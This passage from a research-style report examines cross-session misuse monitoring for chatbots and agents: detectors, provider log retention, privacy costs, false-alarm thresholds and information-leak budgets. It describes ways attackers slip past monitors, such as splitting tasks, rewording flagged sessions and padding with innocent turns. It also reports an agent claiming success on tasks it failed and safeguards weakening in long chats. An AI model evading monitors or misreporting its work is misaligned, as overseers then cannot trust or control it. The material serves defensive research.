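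The harmless histories came from real ChatGPT conversations and from failed attacks, so flagging a user who tried and failed counted as a false alarm. This scoring suits Magnet, which measures only what the user obtained, but a provider would probably want to know about failed attempts too.

Isak and Dressman also tested filling the history with many copies of one session's messages. The 20-message detector's recall stayed between 59% and 71% with up to 15 copies, then fell to 44% with 20 copies and 43% with 25. Magnet's recall varied between 62% and 73%. Repeated items cannot remove anything from Magnet's record, so the variation must come from the language model that reads the sessions, which evidently doesn't always mark the same parts.

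The test covered only the two tasks, and experts had listed the parts of both in advance. Magnet can't detect a harmful task that is missing from its lists. It also assumes that each attacker uses one account, but Isak and Dressman cite threat reports in which attackers used several accounts, sessions or models.

### When an honest user fills the list

Magnet's record only grows, so an honest user who stays long enough may reach the threshold by accident. Suppose a list has six parts, and an honest user has a 2% chance of obtaining each part in any month, independently of the others. The user's chance of holding at least three parts is about one in 6,500 after a month, 12% after a year and 69% after three years. If 30 such people share an office account, the account's chance is 57% after the first month.

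Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to attack histories, and the detectors' performance barely changed. This tested whether ordinary use hides an attacker, but not whether years of ordinary use would make an honest person look like an attacker.

An operator could delete each month's record before starting the next. Over a year, the honest user in this example would then have about a 0.18% chance of a false alarm, instead of 12%. But a patient attacker could exploit this rule by spreading the work over several months, much as a bank customer can spread deposits over several days.

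### A memory of selected messages

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes a monitor that ranks messages by how surprising they are, keeps the top 50 from all sessions and gives them to a language model for a verdict. It doesn't require experts to divide every attack into parts beforehand. Like Brown and colleagues' per-user buffer, it uses a limited memory to keep suspicious messages from getting lost among ordinary ones.

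The accompanying benchmark contains 26 simulated attacks on software agents, each typically spread over 20 to 40 sessions. It also has 28 harmless histories, half of which resemble attacks, for example by containing a long series of routine approvals. Azarafrooz compared the monitor with one that judged each session alone and one that read every user message in a single long log. All three used the same Claude model.

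Azarafrooz then had a stronger model reword the sessions the per-session judge had flagged, so that as many as possible would pass. The reworded sessions kept concrete details such as file names and web addresses, which a monitor could still use to connect them.

| Monitor | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Reworded attacks caught (of 26) | Harmless histories flagged (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 | 14 | 12 |
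| Every message in one log | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 | 19 | 3 |

The per-session judge caught all the original attacks, but it also flagged 12 of the 28 harmless histories. That many false positives would make it hard to use on real customers.

The model did worse when it read the full log than when it read a selection, even though the longest log took up only about 15% of the text it could accept. As with the long transcripts in the previous section, the harmless material seems to have hidden the evidence. Among the reworded attacks, the model reading the full log caught five that the per-session judge missed, but missed six that the per-session judge caught. A provider that adds account-level monitoring therefore has reason to keep checking single sessions.

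Azarafrooz warns that most of the differences are smaller than the margin of error because there are so few cases. The memory may also have done better on reworded attacks partly because the rewording targeted the per-session judge. An attacker who had studied the memory would write different messages.

This study and Isak and Dressman's don't show which method is better. Isak and Dressman tested their own version of the compressed memory, which held 20 messages and ranked them differently. Azarafrooz's memory holds 50 and merges similar ones, so it might handle repeated messages better. It can detect a combination that no expert listed, but a part that looks ordinary may never enter the memory. For example, a question about cello strings is unlikely to rank among the 50 most surprising messages. Magnet would record the answer only if somebody had put it on a list.

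### What providers keep

A monitor can link sessions only if the provider keeps some record of them. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and replies on its most capable models for 30 days. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as espionage campaigns, data extortion campaigns, or a user sending hundreds of variations of a prompt.

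By default, Anthropic's staff can't read these records. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, for example when an automated system has flagged the content. A log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

The change affected businesses with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider doesn't store prompts or replies after answering. Anthropic already stored consumers' chats. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the rule applies to the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2, unless Anthropic expressly authorizes an exception. Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for up to two years even when a customer has zero data retention. It also keeps the safety scores of consumers' flagged chats for up to seven years, and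 the same limits apply to its commercial customers.

OpenAI's default for businesses that use its models through their own software is similar. OpenAI keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or it is reasonably necessary to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, replies and the results of safety classifiers. Approved customers can exclude their content from the logs, but they must then make sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules.

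A 30-day retention period limits what a monitor can link. If a user asks six related questions at equal intervals over two months, the provider has the text of about half of them at any one time. A provider could keep a record like Magnet's for longer than the text, because the record takes only a few bits per user. But once the text is deleted, nobody could check the record against the conversations or search them for a part added to the list later.

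Enforcement also depends on finding links between accounts. After Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign, it spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. Banning only the first account would have left the group free to continue using the others.

### Customers whose data the provider does not keep

Until 2026, OpenAI's monitoring was weaker for customers with zero data retention because its safety systems judged each of their interactions individually. Software often resends the conversation so far with each new message, so such a check can cover a whole session, but it has no access to earlier sessions.

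OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the text, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation with OpenAI to appeal.

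Anthropic had taken the opposite position. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company said it considered the 30-day rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests. It expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not do the same.

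In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that no system can detect behavior over time unless it retains some information. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI differ mainly over who holds the evidence. Anthropic wants enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI leaves the case with the customer and keeps the alert.

Leaving the evidence with the customer works well when one employee of an honest company misuses its account, because the company can read the conversations and deal with the employee. If the company itself is the attacker, it has no reason to investigate, and OpenAI has to decide from a category and a severity level.

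OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention on particular models from a specific customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag. However, OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which would also warn an attacker.

Selective storage may be a greater weakness. According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the consultancy Convective, the system writes an encrypted record when a classifier refers an interaction or a sampling rule selects it, and the record stays in the customer's storage for 30 days. In a pure decomposition attack, the classifier would refer none of the parts, so only the sampling rule could record them. If it selects one interaction in ten and an attacker sends six parts, there is only an 11% chance that the records contain two or more of them.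 A monitor that relied on these records alone would be much better at finding repeated suspicious requests than at finding parts that look harmless.

Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. With its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, businesses can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, manage the encryption keys and have only automated systems review the data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from fall 2026. Eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until it reaches them.

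These arrangements are for businesses. OpenAI's zero retention does not cover its consumer plans, even paid ones, and Anthropic also stores consumer chats.

### Privacy, silence and wrongful bans

The detection results strongly support linking sessions, at least for the most serious harms. In Isak and Dressman's test, a provider that judged each session alone would have missed 93 of the 168 attacks, and Magnet would have missed 42. Linking is harder to justify when an attacker can easily open a second account or use another company's model, because the provider then collects everyone's history and still misses that attacker.

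A monitor that combines a year of chats to stop users from profiling strangers also gathers scattered facts about every user, which creates the same privacy risk it is meant to prevent. Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, writes that people talk to AI about increasingly personal things and that their AI accounts may become some of the most sensitive they have. A thief or an official who obtained a user's combined history could learn far more from it than from any single chat.

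Some people will also stop asking questions if their conversations are linked. Someone who fears a violent partner may need to ask about tracking devices, locks and the partner's legal rights, and may not want a company to connect those questions. The provider can't measure this harm, because the conversations never take place. Deleting harmless histories quickly and telling users what the monitor looks for should reduce the harm, but probably won't eliminate it.

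Like Brown and colleagues' detector, Magnet would flag mostly innocent people, because attackers are rare. If a thousand of a million users were attackers, Magnet would flag 750 of them and nearly 36,000 innocent people at the error rates from its test. Reading all their conversations would be a serious intrusion, so the provider would need a stricter threshold or a second automated check before a person read any of them.

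Deciding how to respond to misuse is harder when people share an account. If one family member misuses it, a ban also takes away the others' work and saved conversations. The provider could instead withhold the next sensitive answer and ask the account holder for an explanation. For a business account, the provider could pass the alert to an administrator, who may know which employee was responsible.

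Users can properly challenge a ban only if somebody can still examine the evidence. Anthropic's limits allow it to keep a safety score five years longer than the text behind it. An old score might still help an investigator decide where to look, but it should not count heavily against a user when nobody can check whether it was right.

### Studying groups instead of individuals

Analysts can find some patterns without tracking a particular person. Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024, analyzes large numbers of conversations together. A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The system groups similar summaries, and another model writes a description of each group. Clio then removes groups that represent too few people and checks the remaining descriptions for private information, so an analyst can learn what a group has in common without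 reading the chats.

Linking accounts can reveal coordinated misuse. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to influence search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts used similar prompts, and Anthropic removed the network. A monitor that followed each account separately could have missed it.

Anthropic has also tried sharing this kind of broad analysis with outsiders. In a pilot called Anthropic Insights, it ran analyses for researchers at Stanford and Oxford on about 250,000 Claude conversations each. It ran another for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, on a similar number of programming sessions. The researchers first tested their settings on public chats, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed them before the full analysis. The pilot included no data from business customers.

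The minimum group size protects individuals, but it also hides a lone attacker. If one user collects facts about the beekeeping teacher over three chats, the summaries will probably end up in three large, harmless groups about hobbies, schools and local news. Clio would be more useful for discovering a new kind of misuse shared by many accounts. Experts could then add the parts of that misuse to a list like Magnet's, and the provider could look for them without people reading everyone's conversations.

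## Setting a threshold or budget for a whole dialogue

A monitor with a longer history has more evidence but also more chances to be wrong. An operator has to choose the total risk at which the monitor acts. The operator needs a threshold to limit how many honest users the monitor interrupts, or a risk budget to limit how much harmful information gets out. A risk budget is a fixed total that a session or user may use up.

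### False alarms

If a check wrongly flags 0.1% of honest turns and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 50 turns is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. Real errors cluster. For example, a nurse whose question triggers the check once will probably trigger it again. Clustering lowers the share of sessions with a false alarm, which can't exceed 5% (50 × 0.1%) in any case.

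Harmful conversations are also rare. Corll's detector had a recall of 90.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.2%. In testing, 82% of its alarms were correct, but one in 18 of the test conversations was an attack. The table shows how the same detector would perform if attacks were more or less common.

| Harmful conversations | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% |
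| 1 in 10,000 | 0.75%, or one in 133 |

At the lowest rate, a million conversations produce about 12,090 alarms, of which 91 are correct. The detector could flag only one harmless conversation in 11,000 if half its alarms were to be correct at the same recall.

An operator can stop the error from growing with each turn by setting the threshold on whole conversations. The operator collects honest conversations, notes the most suspicious score that each one reaches at any turn, and picks a threshold that few of them cross. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a rule of this kind. With n honest conversations and a tolerated false-alarm rate α, the operator uses the most sensitive threshold for which

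(honest conversations flagged + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 honest conversations and an α of 1%, the threshold can flag up to nine of them. An α of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 honest conversations, with none flagged. The limit α holds on average over the collections that the operator might have drawn, and only if future traffic resembles the collection.

### Tests that stay valid however often they are checked

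A monitor that runs after every turn tests the same hypothesis repeatedly, which ordinary significance tests are not designed for. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value will eventually reject a true hypothesis. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured the effect on streams of scores from systems that evaluate language models. A test with a nominal error rate of 5%, repeated at every observation, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A test designed for repeated checking raised them on about 3%.

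Such a test keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. After each turn, the monitor multiplies it by how many times more likely that turn's signal is in a harmful conversation than in an honest one. Suppose a signal appears in 40% of harmful turns and 20% of honest ones. A turn with the signal multiplies the evidence by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and a turn without it multiplies the evidence by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. In an honest conversation, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the expected evidence stays at 1.

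This works like a fair game of chance. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of reaching $1,000, however long he plays. If his chance were higher, he could stop at $1,000 and come out ahead on average, so the game would not be fair. Statisticians call the general result Ville's inequality. If the monitor acts when the evidence reaches 1/α, the chance of a false alarm over the whole conversation is at most α, no matter how often it checks.

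With an α of 0.001, the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1,000. If every turn doubles the evidence, it is 512 after nine turns and 1,024 after ten, so the alarm comes at turn 10. If one of those turns lacks the signal, the alarm comes at turn 12.

The guarantee depends on what the operator knows about honest traffic. The average multiplier in an honest conversation must be at most 1 whatever happened in earlier turns, though the turns don't have to be independent. A nurse who asks about medicines all day might show the signal in 60% of her turns. Her average multiplier would then be 1.5, and the evidence against her would typically pass 1,000 after about 23 turns. The operator has to measure honest traffic separately for different kinds of work, and again whenever the product or its users change.

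When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even with a valid α of 0.001. Among a million conversations with 100 harmful ones, the monitor may raise about 1,000 false alarms. If it also caught every attack, only one alarm in 11 would point to a real attack.

An attacker can also delay the alarm by opening with many innocent turns. Fifty turns without the signal lower the evidence to about 0.0000006, and the alarm then takes 31 turns with the signal instead of ten. CUSUM prevents this by never letting its score fall below zero, but it gives up the fixed limit on false alarms. A compromise is to restart the test at set times and divide α among the tests. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025), which uses such tests to decide when a model has written enough, allows the jth test an error probability of 6α/(π²j²). These allowances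 never add up to more than α, however many restarts there are. With an α of 0.001, the first test raises an alarm when the evidence reaches about 1,645, and the second when it reaches about 6,580. If the monitor restarts after turn 50, the alarm takes 13 turns with the signal instead of 31.

In practice, a single well-chosen threshold does about as well as these tests. Schirmer and colleagues compared their thresholds with two versions of the method in *E-valuator* (2025). That method learns from examples how scores at each step differ between good and bad outputs, then runs a sequential test. One comparison used conversations in which people had tried to make a model misbehave. Llama Guard scored the conversation so far after each turn. All the monitors kept to their false-alarm limits. One version of E-valuator caught the largest share of harmful conversations, though less than 80%, and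 the plain thresholds raised alarms earlier.

On a mathematics task, the version of E-valuator designed to be valid at any time exceeded its limit when Schirmer and colleagues set that limit to 5% or 10%. A likely reason is that the guarantee assumes the multipliers are correct, but E-valuator has to estimate them from data.

### CURA, a tested alarm for software agents

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, August 2026) sets a false-alarm limit for a monitor of agents that operate a desktop computer. A conversation monitor could use the same method, but the failures in the test are botched tasks, not harmful requests, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how well it would work on dialogues. The agent completed 290 of 361 tasks and reported success on 64 of the 71 it failed.

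At each step CURA computes six signals, including phrases such as "not working", unusual timing and how new the current screen is. It combines them into one score and adds up the scores with CUSUM, subtracting an allowance each time. To set the alarm level, Kumar and colleagues started very high and lowered it gradually, testing each level on successful runs to see whether the false-alarm rate was still within the limit. They kept the last level that passed. This procedure needs no examples of failure, which is a major advantage when harmful conversations are rare and varied.

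| Tolerated false-alarm rate | Actual rate | Failures caught | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

Kumar and colleagues repeatedly split the successful runs, holding some out when they set the threshold. CURA then caught 24%, 41% and 56% of failures. An alarm based only on how much text the agent had produced caught 27%, 34% and 38%. A version of CURA built on an always-valid test also stayed within its limit, with a false alarm rate of 9.7% against a tolerated 10%. It raised alarms earlier but caught fewer failures.

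At the 10% setting, about 30 of CURA's 49 alarms were right, because one run in five failed. If one run in 10,000 had failed, only one alarm in about 1,560 would have been right. A provider would need a much stricter limit on false alarms, which would require more data. To certify a false-alarm rate of 0.1% with the same procedure and 95% confidence, Kumar and colleagues would have needed at least 2,995 successful runs without an alarm.

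The alarm level also depends on the model. When the researchers gave the agent a stronger planning model and kept the old level, the false-alarm rate tripled. A provider would have to recalibrate on new honest conversations each time it updated its chatbot. CURA missed every failure in the media-player and document tasks, where the agent tended to fail quickly and without visible trouble. The test included no attempts to evade CURA, and Kumar and colleagues don't claim that it would catch an agent that tried.

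### How much can happen before an alarm

A limit on false alarms protects honest users but puts no limit on the harm that a monitor misses. In October 2026, Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, published one for a monitor that counts bad events and permanently stops the system at the first alarm. Let r be the highest rate of such events in honest use and H the number of turns covered. The monitor averages H always-valid tests, each designed for a different rate above r. If H is at least 8, then by the time of the alarm, or by the end if there is none, the number of bad events exceeds r times the number of turns by at most

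√(½H · (ln(H/α) + (1 − r)/(4r))) + 1

The square root comes from how evidence builds up. If bad events occur at rate r + x, each turn adds at least 2x² on average to the logarithm of the evidence in the best-fitting test. To avoid an alarm for t turns, an attacker has to keep that logarithm below ln(H/α), so 2x²t must also stay below ln(H/α). The number of extra events, xt, is then at most √(½t · ln(H/α)). The other terms allow for gaps between the rates the tests cover and for the event that sets off the alarm.

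With r = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the attacker is limited to about 27 extra events in 100 turns and 304 in 10,000. The limit falls from 27% of turns to 3%, so the bound is useful for a long account history. It has no effect on an eight-turn session, where the limit is 7.7 extra events and only 7.2 are possible.

The bound holds even if the attacker knows the rule and sees the current evidence, but it assumes that the monitor detects every bad event. In a pure decomposition attack, each reply is acceptable, so the monitor counts no bad events and never acts. The bound is also of little use when a single bad event would be a disaster.

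Singh tested the monitor on simulated agent tasks against an attacker who could see the evidence. Violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, and the monitor stopped 45 of 48 runs. The agents also completed or attempted only about half as many tasks. At the original rate, that many tasks would have produced 6.1 violations, so most of the drop came from agents doing less work. The monitor raised no alarms in 48 honest runs, but that result is also consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 6%.

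### A budget for leaked information

A budget on how much the user learns could stop someone whose questions all look too ordinary to cross a threshold on suspicion. Glukhov and colleagues set such a budget with their leakage measure, p₁ · log(p₁/p₀), which rises with the user's confidence in the forbidden answer. They average this measure over the model's possible replies and require the average to stay below a fixed limit for every user in a specified group and every set of k questions.

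If each answer leaks at most ε on average, then k answers leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between answers. That term is zero if the answers are independent once the truth is fixed, but it can also account for the whole leak. Suppose one reply gives a stranger's age plus a random number, and another gives the random number. Each reply alone reveals nothing about the age, so ε is zero, but anyone who has both can subtract to find the age.

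Glukhov and colleagues propose a randomised scheme that stays within the limit. It returns the model's answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise, where t is ε, the limit for each answer, divided by the leak from the most revealing answer. Suppose the total limit is 1 over 100 answers and the dependence term is zero, so ε is 0.01. If the most revealing answer leaks 0.5, t is 0.01/0.5, and the scheme returns the model's answer 2% of the time.

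This scheme greatly reduces the system's usefulness to honest users. It treats every question it covers alike, so someone who asks how many strings a cello has also gets an answer only once in 50 tries. An attacker who asks the most revealing question 100 times has an 87% chance of getting the answer at least once. The limit still holds, because it applies to the average leak and the attacker learns nothing new from getting the same answer again.

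A total budget of 1 is also generous. Measured with natural logarithms, it allows a user's confidence in the forbidden answer to rise from 30% to 90%. Glukhov and colleagues measured the leak from automated decomposition attacks, typically six exchanges long, on biology questions that Llama Guard had flagged as unsafe. The average leak was 0.95 with one attacking model and 0.59 with another, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 for a jailbreaking method, so a budget of 1 would have allowed the average attack. Cutting the budget to 0.1 would reduce the share of questions answered to 0.2%.

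A better scheme could waste fewer answers, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that any scheme that limits what an attacker can learn about a subject also limits what honest users can learn about it. Honest users lose little only if they want different information than the attacker does, and the privacy officer wants the same information as the stalker.

A running total is more practical when the operator can estimate what each answer reveals. In the beekeeping example, the logarithms of the three traits were 1.0, 1.7 and 1.9. A budget of 3 would leave at least 40 of the town's 40,000 adults as candidates. The assistant could reveal that the person is left-handed and teaches, for a total of 2.7, but would then refuse to discuss hobbies.

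A refusal can also reveal information. Suppose the user asks whether the person keeps bees, and only one of the 80 candidates does. If the assistant refuses only when the true answer is yes, the user can infer the answer from the refusal. The assistant therefore has to use only the question and its earlier answers to decide whether to respond. It should refuse whenever any possible answer would exceed the budget.

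### Privacy budgets

Database researchers have used budgets like this for years. Under differential privacy, a system adds random noise to its answers so that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. An ε of 0.1 allows a change of about 10%. Each query uses up some of the budget, and the simplest way to track the total is to add up the ε of every query.

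A more advanced rule gives a lower total for many small queries, because their privacy losses partly cancel out. For 10,000 queries with a privacy loss of 0.01 each, the simple sum is 100. The advanced rule gives about 6.3, with a one-in-a-million chance that the loss is larger.

Both rules originally required the analyst to fix the number of queries and the privacy loss from each in advance. In practice, analysts look at one result before choosing the next query, and chatbot users do the same. In *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) asked which rules still hold under these conditions. They defined a filter, which cuts off access before the loss exceeds a fixed budget, and an odometer, which reports an upper limit on the loss so far. The simple sum works as both, even when the analyst sets the loss for each query after seeing earlier answers. The advanced rule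 does not, because it can fail when the analyst decides whether to continue based on the results, just as a p-value can mislead when it is checked repeatedly.

Rogers, Roth and colleagues built a valid filter that grows at the same rate as the advanced rule but with larger constants. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) later removed the need for larger constants. A provider that wants to count many small leaks as less than their sum would need a similar proof for its own measure. Until it has one, using the plain sum is safer, provided that each leak is counted at its true worst case.

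Chatbot replies rarely have a privacy loss that can be calculated this way. A database can add noise to a count and calculate ε from the amount of noise, but an assistant that tells a user where a stranger works can't make the answer slightly wrong. Differential privacy also assumes that the reader may already know everything else. If a reply gave the stranger's age plus a random number, differential privacy would count the age as fully revealed, because the reader might already have the random number. Its losses can therefore be added up without a separate term for how the replies depend on each other. Estimates of what one chatbot reply reveals usually don't make this assumption, so their sum can miss what the replies reveal together.

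### Separate budgets and refills

A provider could keep separate budgets for different harms, so that questions about a private person don't count toward a limit on questions about software flaws. Separate budgets make each refusal easier to explain, but the total can grow unnoticed. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) examined a system that sent Apple noisy data about emojis, new words and other things people typed. The limit on privacy loss, ε, was only 1 or 2 for each item. But each type of data had its own budget, and the budgets for the four types Apple had first announced allowed a total ε of up to 16 a day.

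False alarms add up across categories in the same way. Ten monitors with an α of 0.001 each can wrongly flag up to 1% of honest sessions. To keep the total at 0.1%, the operator has to give each monitor an α of 0.0001. If the evidence doubles each turn, the stricter α delays the alarm from turn 10 to turn 14. An attacker could also spread a task over several categories, so a provider with separate budgets still needs a limit on the total across categories.

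Apple's budgets refilled every day with no lifetime limit. After 30 days, a user could have used up a total budget of 480, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of e⁴⁸⁰ and so provides no meaningful protection. *Cohere* (2023), which describes a system for managing such budgets, states that periodic refills "fundamentally" undermine the guarantees of differential privacy. Instead of refilling budgets, its system removes people from the dataset once their budgets are used up and adds new people.

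Refilling a budget makes sense when the old information goes out of date. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that gave marketers noisy statistics about what LinkedIn's members read and refilled the budget every month. LinkedIn kept the underlying data for only 30 days, so each new budget applied mostly to new data. By the same reasoning, a chatbot provider could refill a budget for somebody's weekly schedule but not for the fact that she is left-handed. Resetting a budget every day, as a bank resets its daily total, would ignore that the user still remembers yesterday's answers.

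Old evidence about intent, such as a refusal from last year, reveals little about what a user wants today, but the user still has any information that was leaked. A provider could therefore let suspicion expire after some months but keep a permanent record of the most dangerous information the user has obtained. Neither the Apple nor the LinkedIn study tested this on conversations.

### Heavy honest users

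Any fixed budget affects heavy users first. If an honest user's answers leak 0.002 each on average, the total reaches 1 after 500 answers, or 25 days at 20 answers a day. Thresholds have a similar effect. A user with 1,000 sessions a year and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in each has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm that year, if the errors are independent. To keep that user's yearly risk at 1%, the operator would have to set the false-alarm rate α to 0.00001 per session. If the evidence doubled each turn, the alarm would then come at turn 17.

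LinkedIn dealt with this by recording how much of a budget each analyst would have used before it enforced any limit. The records showed that an information budget of 3,000 units, based mainly on the number of results returned, would leave more than 93% of analysts unaffected. A limit of 30 on queries whose possible answers the system couldn't list in advance would leave more than 95% unaffected. A chatbot provider could also record use for a month before enforcing a budget. But if it then accepted the same 7% as LinkedIn, it would inconvenience 70,000 of every million users.

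Counting only new information against the budget would also help. LinkedIn's system gave the same noisy answer to the same query on the same data, so an analyst could not average out the noise by asking again. A chatbot could repeat an earlier answer without counting it again, so a student who asks for the same explanation five times would use no more of the budget than one who asks once.

Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues assume that analysts don't pool their results, but note that a provider could instead make all analysts at one company share a budget. A shared budget stops colleagues from getting around the limit by dividing a task, but one of them can use it up for everybody. *Big Bird* (2025) describes a similar attack on a proposed system for measuring web advertising. A malicious site sends a visitor through many domains it controls, and each domain draws on the privacy budget that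 the visitor's browser shares among all sites. A single visit can exhaust the budget and leave honest sites with no measurements. In an office of 30 with a shared chatbot budget, one careless or hostile employee could lock out everyone else.

A provider can also give larger limits to customers with a clean record, but attackers can earn a clean record too. Singh tested agents that had passed an assessment and then worked unmonitored. They committed 96 violations in 192 tasks when an attacker was active, and none in 191 tasks without one. Singh proves that the expected number of extra violations grows in proportion to the number of unmonitored tasks. A provider that relaxes a budget for trusted customers should therefore keep monitoring them.

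### Graded responses

Because most alarms may be wrong, the response has to depend on how likely an alarm is to be right. If that probability is p, acting is worthwhile when p times the harm prevented exceeds (1 − p) times the harm done to an honest user. If one alarm in 133 is right, the harm prevented has to be more than 132 times the harm to an honest user. A short question to the user may meet this condition when suspending the account would not. Mishra and colleagues recommend a series of responses that starts with asking about the user's intent, moves to added friction and a stricter model, and ends with closing the session, but they did not test the series.

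Asking a clarifying question is the mildest step. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports interviews with users and mental-health professionals about refusals. Both groups wanted the assistant to ask what a person meant before refusing, and to distinguish levels of risk. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) benchmarks whether a model becomes helpful again after a user explains a harmless purpose. Both studies concern the benefit to honest users. An attacker can lie in reply to a clarifying question, so asking one should not reset the evidence or the budget.

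It's also unclear how well telling a model to ask for clarification works. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes instructions to ask one question when missing context could change whether the model should answer. Its main finding is that such standing instructions affect how readily a model refuses more than how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

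The next step is to restrict the response. The assistant could give general information and withhold the detail that completes the harmful whole, or a stronger model could take over. Ma and colleagues' THRD gives restricted answers at medium scores, but their tests did not measure the effect of this step separately. Kumar and colleagues tested a handover in which a stronger model inspected the agent's work when CURA raised an alarm, then corrected it or made the agent plan again. The stronger model stepped in on 38 of 70 failed tasks and rescued 23. Using it to plan all 70 from the start also rescued 23. There was no comparison in which the stronger model stepped in at random moments, so it's uncertain how much of the benefit came from the timing of the alarms.

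Human review works best after a second automated check. Suppose that check keeps 90% of the correct alarms and 1% of the false ones. The 12,090 alarms per million conversations would shrink to about 200, of which two in five would be correct. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewers would need about 34 hours instead of 2,000. A real second check would do worse, because the conversations that the first check got wrong are harder to judge than average. None of these studies tested human review.

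Stopping has the most direct evidence, but it reduces the number of tasks completed. When Kumar and colleagues ended each run at the first alarm, at a false-alarm rate of 10%, the share of tasks completed fell from 80.3% to 72.3%. THRD's permanent refusal also stopped some attacks, but Ma and colleagues did not measure its effect on honest users. Singh's monitor stopped nearly every attacked run and halved the number of tasks carried out. In a chatbot, stopping a session disrupts an honest user less than stopping an account, since the user can start again in a new chat. An attacker can also start again, unless the evidence and the budget carry over to the new chat.

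## Conversations that harm the person having them

Risk can also build up for the user when no attacker is involved. Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister and tells an assistant about it every evening. Each reply is sympathetic and would pass a check that looks at one turn at a time. After a month she sleeps badly, has stopped answering the phone and is certain that her sister has always resented her, although no reply told her to stop answering or to believe this.

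### What accumulates

These conversations change the user's state, including how certain or distressed she is, how well she sleeps and how much she relies on the assistant instead of other people. This differs from a decomposition attack, in which the user's capabilities grow.

Leaked information can't be taken back, but a user's distress may ease after a night's sleep or a talk with a friend. A record that only grows, like Magnet's, would therefore describe the user less accurately than a running total that fades over time.

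A user's state of mind is also harder to observe than the facts an assistant has revealed, because a transcript contains all of those facts but only as much about the user's mind as she chose to write. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article by psychiatrists and other researchers, points out that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind. Psychiatric patients at the highest risk sometimes say the least, and a person whose thoughts seem disconnected from reality may be no danger to anyone.

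Someone in distress usually isn't trying to evade a monitor and may say plainly what is wrong. Recognizing such a conversation can be easier than deciding what to do about it.

### Safeguards that weaken as the chat grows

The model's behavior can change over a long conversation too. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training may degrade in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI also said that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through content it should have blocked.

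In another of its examples, a user who has gone two nights without sleep enthusiastically announces that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might take this as play, explore the idea with friendly curiosity and so reinforce it, even though none of its replies would be forbidden.

Microsoft had faced a similar problem in 2023. According to Morrin and colleagues, it temporarily capped the length of chats with its Bing chatbot after finding that longer chats were more likely to stray from the intended tone.

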